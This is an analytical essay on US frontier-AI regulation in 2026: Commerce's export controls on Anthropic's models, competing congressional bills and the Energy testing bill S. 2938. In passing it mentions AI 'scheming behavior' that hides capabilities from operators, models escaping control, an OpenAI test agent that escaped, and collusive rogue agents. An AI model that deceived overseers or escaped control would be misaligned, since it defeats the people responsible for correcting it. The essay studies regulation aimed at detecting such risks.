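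Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the authority plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Export law covers "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Some of a model's answers might meet that definition, for example if they helped a user operate cyberattack software. The published text fits this argument poorly. It controlled the models themselves rather than particular answers, and did not name the controlled items for which the models were necessary, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

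It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the user receives only an answer. The law firm Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. BIS still has them on its website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS had none.

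Commerce's best reply is that access to a model can transfer some of its abilities even though the weights never move. In a process called distillation, a rival puts huge numbers of questions to the model and uses the answers to train its own. Harvard Law Review finds the argument unpersuasive because the regulations treat a similar case differently. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The analogy is good but not decisive, because a rival can automate the questions and carry out distillation at scale. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this.

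Another objection is that Lutnick's letter required a licence for users from every country, although the provision on military intelligence concerns only a defined set of countries. A Canadian programmer therefore lost access because of a risk involving China or Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but considers a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

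Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies. They also asked, in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), whether other models had the same capability and what Anthropic had to do to regain permission. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Its lawyers say in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (Spencer Fane, 2026) that it dropped the case after access returned.

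No court therefore ruled on the theory, and Commerce can use it again. A developer losing revenue every day has good reason to settle before a judge rules. The unsettled law could also hurt the government in a real emergency, if a company with more time or less to lose refused to comply and won in court.

### Permission in practice

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. OpenAI complied, but RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the company objected to making this process "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

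Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this licensing in practice. He made the case in the centre's article that summer and again in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare. By his account, the President had taken control of what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. He argues that no single step creates a licensing system, but that together the steps amount to one, because any developer that has watched Anthropic lose its models will treat a government request as an instruction. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had reached much the same view by 26 June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

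The administration's order describes the framework as voluntary and disclaims licensing, which is legally correct. OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone without breaking the order, and Anthropic faced a formal licence requirement only for foreign users and only after release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) also says the framework has no permitting requirement.

Kessler's testimony makes that defence hard to sustain. When Rep. Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the path in the order. Lutnick also wrote that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Conner is right about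 the practical effect, at least for large companies that expect to need the government's goodwill.

The result is still a poor substitute for a licence. A developer has to seek approval but does not get a published standard, a deadline for the decision or a right of appeal. For this reason, Anthropic, which wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, asked for a process set out in statute. The order also protects the public less than a licence would, because its review focuses on cyberattack and other national-security concerns and comes shortly before release. It therefore does little about dangers during training or internal use.

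Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October Conner wrote that outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who had access under it. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a public list of dangerous tasks could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass the tests. The law firm Paul Weiss expected the government to classify the benchmarks. But the government could still publish its deadlines, its grounds for refusal and the name of the deciding official without revealing the test questions.

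The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it imposed the export control. Earlier in 2026 the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export control. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, wrote in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's first priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic".

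The evidence on the government's motive is mixed. Amazon's report gave officials a security reason to act, and they restored access in less than three weeks. They also held back OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the government. But Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell a security decision from a reprisal. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration that can cut off a developer's revenue can extract concessions, including on what models may say. Energy would be as exposed to this pressure as Commerce, since the President can dismiss the head of either department.

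### Promoting and restricting the same products

Another problem, specific to Commerce, is that it also helps AI companies sell abroad. A July 2025 executive order required the department to set up a programme to promote exports of American AI, from chips to finished applications. Less than a year later, the department barred foreigners from using two of the country's most advanced models. In his post on the return of Fable 5, Lutnick combined the two jobs by saying that approving the model would strengthen America's leadership in AI. An official with both duties can always describe an approval as a success, while a refusal counts as a failure to promote exports.

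The government also has money at stake. In August 2025 Intel agreed to sell it a stake of about 10 per cent for $8.9 billion, paid from federal awards that Intel had not yet received. That month Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licences. Under a deal like that, the government loses potential revenue whenever BIS refuses a licence. Neither deal concerns access to AI models, but chipmakers profit when developers train larger ones. If Commerce had to license training, a refusal could reduce demand for products in which the government has a financial interest.

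CAISI could also become dependent on the companies. After the June episode, Anthropic promised to assign staff to work alongside government evaluators, provide a "significant compute allocation" for their testing and contribute its own evaluations. CAISI may well need the help, and outside testers learn from a model's engineers. But a licensing agency that relied on an applicant's computers and test designs would find it harder to refuse that applicant. Congress could avoid this by funding the testing or charging every developer a fee.

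A serious argument for Commerce is that it may be harder to capture than a regulator of AI alone. The legal scholar Jonathan Macey argued in 1992 that an agency that regulates one industry is easier to capture, because its officials hear mostly from that industry and depend on it for support. Commerce deals with fishing fleets, steelmakers, software companies and many others, and no AI developer can offer it everything it wants. The June episode partly supports this argument, since a captured agency would probably not have cut off customers worldwide from a leading developer's newest models.

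The protection is weaker than one would expect from the number of industries, because chipmakers, cloud providers and software companies mostly gain when AI sells well. On many licensing decisions, their interests would match the developers'. A broad department can also trade away a security measure for other goals. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, BIS suspended for a year a rule that extended its export blacklist to companies owned by those already on it. By July 2026, the bureau had not added anyone to the blacklist since October, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS figures cited by S&P Global. At the time, BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

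## The 2026 bills that place the regulator in Commerce

On 4 June 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft, released eight days before Commerce made Anthropic withdraw its models, would give the department's testing centre a firmer legal basis. Most of the bills that followed would also place the regulator in Commerce, but they differ widely in the powers and resources they would give the department.

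### The June draft and the July bill

The June draft ran to 269 pages and also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would have written CAISI into statute, under a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. CAISI now exists only because one Secretary created it, and another could close it. The official *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, fees from the industry, and authority to pay technical experts above the standard government scale. The annual sum is ten times what Congress set aside for the centre in March 2024.

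CAISI would still have had little power over developers. It would have written voluntary standards, evaluated AI systems and licensed private verification organisations. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire a licensed verifier to check it. The Attorney General could have sought fines and injunctions against companies that broke these rules, but no official could have blocked a model simply because it was dangerous.

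Under the draft, Commerce would also have relied on Energy's help. Energy and NIST would have run a joint programme to test AI systems, partly at the national laboratories. The laboratories would have charged for their resources unless the Secretary of Commerce waived the payment.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

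On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress. The bill shows some signs of haste; for instance, it refers several times to lettered subsections of its definitions, but the definitions are numbered.

Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, complained that the July bill never mentions CAISI and gives CAISI's work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) supports the complaint. The Under Secretary first appears in the definitions, where a single sentence has the Secretary of Commerce appoint this person. Later sections give the Under Secretary many duties, including writing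 three sets of regulations within 180 days. No section creates an office, authorises an appropriation or allows special hiring or pay. The only money comes from fees on large developers, which may cover only the cost of keeping a register of them.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | CAISI, under a director | an Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Who appoints the head | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce |
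| Money | $100 million a year for three years, plus fees from developers and verifiers | fees to cover the cost of registration |
| Hiring | pay above the standard scale for technical experts | no special power |
| Power to stop a model | injunctions against breaches of the Act | the same, plus emergency orders |
| State laws | overrides laws aimed at AI model development, for three years | overrides laws on safety disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, with no end date |

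The July bill could still work without the missing office. The Secretary could assign existing staff, including CAISI's, to the Under Secretary, and Congress could provide money in a later spending law. But the regulator's capacity would then depend on annual budget negotiations and on a Secretary who also has to promote the industry.

The appointment raises a similar problem because the Secretary would choose the new under secretary without Senate confirmation, while the President nominates Commerce's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The LessWrong critique attributes this difference mainly to the change of title, since the duties had belonged to a CAISI director whom the Secretary would appoint. Appointing without confirmation is quicker, but the new regulator would owe the job entirely to the Secretary.

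### What the July bill licenses

The July bill requires licences for verifiers, not for models. An applicant submits a plan setting out its tests, procedure for correcting faults and staff qualifications. The Under Secretary may license the applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the verifier loses its independence, its methods become obsolete, or models it has verified turn out to be too dangerous. In that last case, the verifier can keep its licence if it shows that it identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to act.

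Only a "very large" developer has to hire a verifier. Such a company has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe its response to the verifier, which then has seven days to judge whether that response is adequate. The Under Secretary can order extra assessments at any time.

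An unfavorable report from a verifier does not block a model's release. The bill penalizes developers that refuse a verifier access, fail to file a required report or mislead the Under Secretary, but it has no express penalty for rejecting a verifier's advice. The standard for safeguards is also loose, because it accepts them if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with very large expected benefits could therefore lawfully carry a very large risk.

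*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that supports this approach, argues against simply paying CAISI to run the tests. It says that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a system safe, and that the best independent work comes from a few small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Licensing would give these groups a market and attract investment. This is a good argument for funding more testers, but expert officials would still be needed, because the Under Secretary cannot judge whether a verifier's methods are adequate without knowing what adequate methods look like.

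The July bill contains one permission requirement for developers themselves. Starting a year after enactment, a large developer would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. This requirement probably falls under the Administrative Procedure Act's broad definition of a license. But the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill states no ground on which the Under Secretary could refuse it.

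The revenue tests leave a gap that matters for superintelligence. Even a "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue over three years. A company could raise billions of dollars from investors, sell nothing and train a model far above the compute threshold without having to register, publish a safety framework or hire a verifier. It would still have to report serious incidents and be subject to an emergency order. The Under Secretary could not close the gap, because the bill allows the thresholds only to be raised.

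### How an emergency order would work

The July bill's main new power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. The Secretary could therefore halt a training run, which S. 5616 would not have allowed. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping someone make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires only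 that the risk exist now, even if the harm is years away. A court might read "imminent" closer to its ordinary meaning, but until one did, the Secretary would have wide discretion.

An order would go through two stages, starting with a provisional order that the Secretary can issue on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show "adequate evidence" for the order, but can also choose the hearing officer.

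To keep the restrictions in force, the Secretary must issue a final order, with a written finding of the facts and reasons, before the provisional order expires. If a developer asked for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days, five days would remain before the provisional order expired. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times with a new finding each time.

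The developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington. The judge can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the restrictions stay in force during the challenge unless the court suspends them. During the provisional stage, the courts can hear only constitutional claims. Violating a provisional or final order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

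This procedure would have helped Anthropic in June 2026, mainly because every order must describe the source of the danger, any correction that would remove it and the conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic had to find these out by negotiating. The hearing would have been less useful, because even if Anthropic had asked for one on 12 June, the day Lutnick's letter arrived, a decision would not have been due until 12 July, 12 days after Commerce lifted the controls.

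Lutnick would also have had to meet a stricter test, because the bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if it is "not publicly available". Anthropic's finding that weaker models could reproduce the exploit would have been strong evidence against an order, at least if those models were already on sale.

The July bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June order, because Commerce could have argued that it was acting on a different ground, the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models. Export controls would therefore remain a possible way to avoid the hearing and the court.

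An emergency power is useful only if officials learn of the danger in time. The July bill requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and large developers to summarise the risks of internal use every three months. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. All of this information comes from the developer, except the verifier's reports. The bill does not require anyone to give notice of a planned training run, nor does it require chip sellers or data centres to report on their customers.

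### Three proposals in December

Trahan later revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, though she has said the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version, unlike the July bill, would not override stronger state laws. It still relies on private verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Dropping the limits on state law answers Bullock's main objection to the June draft, but it also removes much of the bill's appeal to supporters such as Rep. Scott Peters. He praised the July version as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office.

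Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a true licence, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials would base their decisions on tests by private verifiers. In September, Schiff had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that researchers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", and had called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising ideas.

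The MONITOR Act would depend on its regulator's capacity far more than either version of the FRONTIER Act would. If every release needed approval, a shortage of examiners could delay harmless models. An understaffed office that can act only by emergency order may miss a dangerous model, but it doesn't delay harmless ones.

Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Under the act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

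Evaluators inside a company can see a model before it has any outside users. At $400,000 a year each, ten evaluators at each of five developers would cost $20 million, only a fifth of the annual sum in the June draft. Keeping them independent would be harder than paying for them, because they would work alongside engineers who earn far more and whose employer might later hire them. Congress could reduce the risk by moving evaluators between companies and restricting the jobs they may take afterwards.

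The provision of the SAFE AI Act most relevant to superintelligence would let CAISI require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because inspectors can count chips but there is no agreed scale for general ability. Both kinds of limit would apply while a developer was still building a dangerous system.

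The sponsors present the Act as a minimum that states could exceed. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, said it "leaves room for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, without the 18-month wait that applies to most of the Act.

The SAFE AI Act builds on CAISI, while Hashim and colleagues say only that the other two proposals would create a new regulator within Commerce. Their article does not cover budgets or appointments, the July bill's two weakest points. Congress has little time to act on any of the three proposals before its session ends on 3 January 2027. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the next Congress, so these proposals are probably starting points for next year's bills.

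### Anthropic's draft and other proposals

Anthropic, one of the main companies that any such law would regulate, has also proposed a role for Commerce. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Evaluators would register with Commerce, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

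The government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Commerce would have to ask a judge to block the model, according to Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*.

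Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own and called the policies "sensible". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considered the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. The comparison with the July bill is fair. Under that bill the Secretary acts first and a court reviews the decision later, while under Anthropic's draft the government has to persuade a judge first. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from orders like the one Anthropic received in June, but it would delay action in a real emergency. The judge would also have to weigh technical evidence from a department with no testing results of its own, unless CAISI or an evaluator supplied them.

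In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for laws and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. The committee's release, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), presents them as a framework rather than a bill. They could still matter more than many bills, because Cantwell would normally become committee chair if Democrats took control of the Senate. The committee is responsible for legislation on standards and measurement, which are NIST's main work.

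A narrower House bill from Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would have Commerce collect reports of dangerous AI activity. Developers would have seven days to report, and Commerce would pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

The "kill switch" bill is the main exception to the preference for Commerce, since it would let Homeland Security shut down or restrict dangerous models. Its sponsors unveiled it in July after OpenAI's test agent escaped (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Homeland Security contains the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, so it is a reasonable choice for handling a model that is breaking into other companies' computers, but its experience with incident reporting is less encouraging.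 Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks to that agency. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents were serious enough to report.

The kill switch bill would also conflict with the July FRONTIER Act, under which no other law could authorise an order against an imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly referred to the Act's section on emergency orders. If Congress passed both bills without resolving the conflict, a developer could challenge a Homeland Security order as unlawful while its model was still running.

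### Why so many authors chose Commerce

The sponsors' reasons mostly concern whether and how the federal government should regulate AI. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in Bloomberg Government that they wanted a national framework that would protect Americans, support innovation and keep the United States in the lead. Jacobs said that no industry should police itself. These arguments support having a federal regulator, but they would also support putting it in Energy or in a new agency.

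One likely reason for placing the regulator in Commerce is that the department already has CAISI, and enlarging an existing body is easier than creating one. This explanation fits the June draft and the SAFE AI Act. It fits the July bill less well, because that bill keeps Commerce but leaves out CAISI, which would be the best reason for choosing the department.

Committee jurisdiction may also have influenced the choice of Commerce. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which DLA Piper describes as responsible for many AI matters. House rules give that committee authority over "interstate and foreign commerce generally", and the July bill uses similar words throughout its definitions, though the wording may simply reflect Congress's constitutional power over commerce. Beyer said that the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were working with "committees of jurisdiction",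 but he did not say this determined their choice of department.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it first appears. The House Energy and Commerce Committee also oversees the general management of the Energy Department, so its members could have given the work to Energy without losing control of the bill. In the Senate, the 2025 bill for compulsory testing at Energy still went to the Commerce Committee, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The July FRONTIER Act left out CAISI, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it still went to the House science committee as well as to Energy and Commerce.

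Committee jurisdiction may better explain why neither the June draft nor the July bill gives BIS a role, despite its experience with licensing. Export controls belong to the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House and the Banking Committee in the Senate. A bill that relied on BIS would probably have needed both committees' cooperation.

By December, Commerce had also been controlling releases for half a year. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as formalising the administration's existing approach. A senator who wants release approvals to follow published rules can act sooner by regulating Commerce, which already grants them, than by moving the job to another agency.

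The drafters also seem to have borrowed from one another. Private verifiers appear in the June draft, both versions of the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, and Anthropic's draft has similar evaluators. The July bill and Anthropic's draft both use the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and Bot Mutiny traces the wording of Anthropic's draft to California's AI laws. The number of proposals that choose Commerce is good evidence that Congress would accept it as the regulator, but much weaker evidence that it is the best choice, because few of the drafters seem to have weighed it against Energy or a new agency.

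## The 2025 Senate bill for compulsory testing at the Energy Department

Before any of the 2026 bills appeared, two senators had chosen the Department of Energy instead. On 29 September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938), which would make developers of the largest models take part in a testing programme there. In 2023 the same senators had called for licences from an independent body. The 2025 bill is more modest, as it postpones the choice of a permanent regulator. Its stated purpose is to give Congress the "empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needs for federal oversight.

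### Who must take part and what they must hand over

The bill applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. It covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A company that heavily retrained another developer's published model could therefore have to take part, even if its own work needed little computation.

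The duties in S. 2938 begin early, because the bill covers a developer once it takes "steps to initiate a training run". S. 5616, the 2024 bill for a review office in Commerce, might not have applied to a model until it had users in the United States. But the drafting of S. 2938 is not quite consistent, because it defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" above the threshold, and a developer could argue that a half-trained model does not yet qualify.

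Each developer would have to participate in the programme and give the Secretary of Energy, on request, any material needed to carry it out. The bill's list includes the underlying code, training data, model weights and detailed information about the architecture and training. CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, gets access only if developers agree. The weights are the most valuable item for a tester, who can use them to retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests and so find out what it can do. A tester with only the public interface must first get past the developer's safeguards.

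A breach would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum, whereas S. 5616 capped the fine at that amount. A company could owe the fine without releasing a model, for example if it refused to hand over the weights while still testing the model internally. But the bill has very little on enforcement. It doesn't specify who would impose the fine or how a developer could contest it, and it gives Energy no express power to enter a building or ask a court to stop a release.

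### What Energy would test for

Energy would have 90 days to set up the programme, which would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its operators, for example by hiding its abilities. S. 5616 barred officials from requiring developers to test for anything beyond chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, whereas S. 2938 would have Energy test for the behaviour that makes a highly capable system dangerous even when its users mean well.

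The bill's definitions are too broad in places. Loss of control includes any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that wrote 300 words when its user asked for 200 would qualify. Adverse incidents also include a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition or labour markets, which testers can't measure by attacking a model in a laboratory. Because S. 2938 doesn't punish developers for incidents, the broad definitions mainly risk muddling the data, and Energy could separate trivial failures from serious ones when it designed the tests.

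The testers would have to use jailbreaks at least as strong as those expected in the real world, and red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by third parties and "blind" evaluations, presumably ones in which the testers do not know whose model they are testing.

Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks found, and Congress would receive an analysis of the results, but the bill does not require Energy to publish anything. This fits poorly with the sponsors' case for the bill. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), a release from Senator Hawley's office, promised "real transparency" and said the bill would better inform the American people. Secrecy makes sense for a test of whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, but there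 is much less reason to withhold findings about jobs or civil liberties.

The bill does not require developers to report incidents that happen after release. Daniel Ho of Stanford University has argued for combining testing before deployment with such reporting, so that the government can learn how a system behaves in use, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

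### Why the bill does not create a licence

Some press reports described S. 2938 as an approval system. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that developers could not deploy a model until it met the bill's "required safety criteria" and would pay $1 million for each day a model ran without "government clearance". Biometric Update referred to "pre-market approvals".

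The bill sets no safety criteria and does not require clearance before release. Its ban on deployment applies to a person who is not "in compliance with subsection (a)", which requires only that developers participate in the programme and hand over material. If Energy's testers found that a model gave a novice most of the help needed to make a pathogen, they would describe the danger in their report and could recommend safeguards. A developer that had met those duties could ignore the recommendations and release the model immediately, without paying a fine. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, which draws on the sponsors' memo, correctly reports that developers could not deploy until they complied with the programme's requirements.

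The bill never defines participation, so Energy might turn the programme into something closer to a licence. If the Secretary decided that a developer had not participated until testing was complete, a slow test would delay a release, and repeated requests for material could delay it further. A developer would have a good case in court, because the bill has Energy "offer" testing and never requires developers to wait for the results before release. But many companies would probably wait rather than risk a fine of at least $1 million a day.

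S. 2938 probably does not create a license, even under the Administrative Procedure Act's broad definition. Developers would not apply for permission and no official would grant it, because the statute itself would make release lawful for a developer that had cooperated. The disclosure statement in the July 2026 FRONTIER Act, which developers must file before they can operate, is closer to a license under that definition.

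Chemical Facility Security News' *S 2938 Introduced* (2025) accepts that the bill gives Energy no regulatory oversight but calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into an active one. That growth is not certain, because Congress would have to pass another law. But test results can have consequences the bill does not provide for. A classified Energy report describing a serious weakness in a model's safeguards would give Commerce much better grounds for an export control than it had against Anthropic in June 2026.

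### The plan due within 360 days

The programme's most important product would be a plan for permanent federal oversight. The Secretary would have to send it to Congress within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. If Energy took the full 90 days to start the programme, it would have about nine months to test models and draw conclusions.

The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures, "licensing requirements" and regulatory structures based on the test results. The senators were therefore still open to licensing, but first wanted evidence about which dangers a licence should address and what a developer should have to prove. This is a reasonable approach, given the lack of precise standards for licensing AI.

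The plan must also suggest any changes to federal oversight that a permanent system would need, which could include more money, a new office in an existing department or a separate regulator. S. 2938 would thus use Energy to gather the evidence without committing Congress to Energy as the regulator. A weakness of this arrangement is that the Secretary would be advising Congress on whether to enlarge the Secretary's own department or give the work to another body. Congress could discount that advice, but only the third-party assessors would have the same access to the test results.

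The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. An end date suits an experiment, and it would force Congress to look at the results. But the bill sets no end date for the developers' duties, which would remain in law and refer to a programme that no longer existed.

Seven years is also a long time to keep a fixed compute threshold. The Secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which normally needs the President's signature. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of ability was halving about every eight months. If that continued, a developer could match a 10^26 model after seven years with roughly a 1,400th of the computation. Requiring Congress's approval would stop a Secretary from extending the law to small companies,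 but it would also let a few opponents in the Senate keep dangerous models outside the law.

### Superintelligence and nationalisation

S. 2938 is unusual in defining artificial superintelligence and addressing what the government should do about it. A system would qualify if it met three conditions, or could easily be modified to meet them: it can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, it matches or exceeds human performance in most domains, and it can potentially change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The usual definition sets a higher bar, requiring a system to outperform the best human experts at practically everything. The bill's lower bar is useful because it should produce an earlier warning.

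The programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent or threaten human existence. If superintelligence "seems likely to arise", Energy would also propose options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Under nationalisation, the government would take over the companies or their most advanced projects. The bill only requires proposals, so any takeover would need separate legal authority. A single government project would be easier to inspect and halt than several competing companies, but the system would be no safer to build if nobody knew how to control it.

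As a more practical step towards prevention, Energy's 360-day plan would have to outline proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware, computing resources and cloud services. A government that wanted to forbid training a superintelligence would need something like this to find developers who did not come forward.

S. 2938 itself gives no official the power to stop a training run or restrict a model's use inside a company. Energy might see a danger earlier than under a law that applied only at release, but it could then do nothing except inform Congress. The SAFE AI Act, a 2026 proposal, is much stronger on this point because it would let CAISI require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

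### Why Energy, and what the critics answered

Neither Hawley's release nor the sponsors' memo, as Axios quotes it, explains the choice of Energy. The Office of Senator Luján (2023) gave a reason in its summary of a different bill, which would have had NIST and Energy build places to test AI systems. It wrote that Energy, through its national laboratories, had "the strongest technical expertise in AI" of any federal agency. Hawley and Blumenthal may well have had the same reason, particularly as their bill calls for classified testing.

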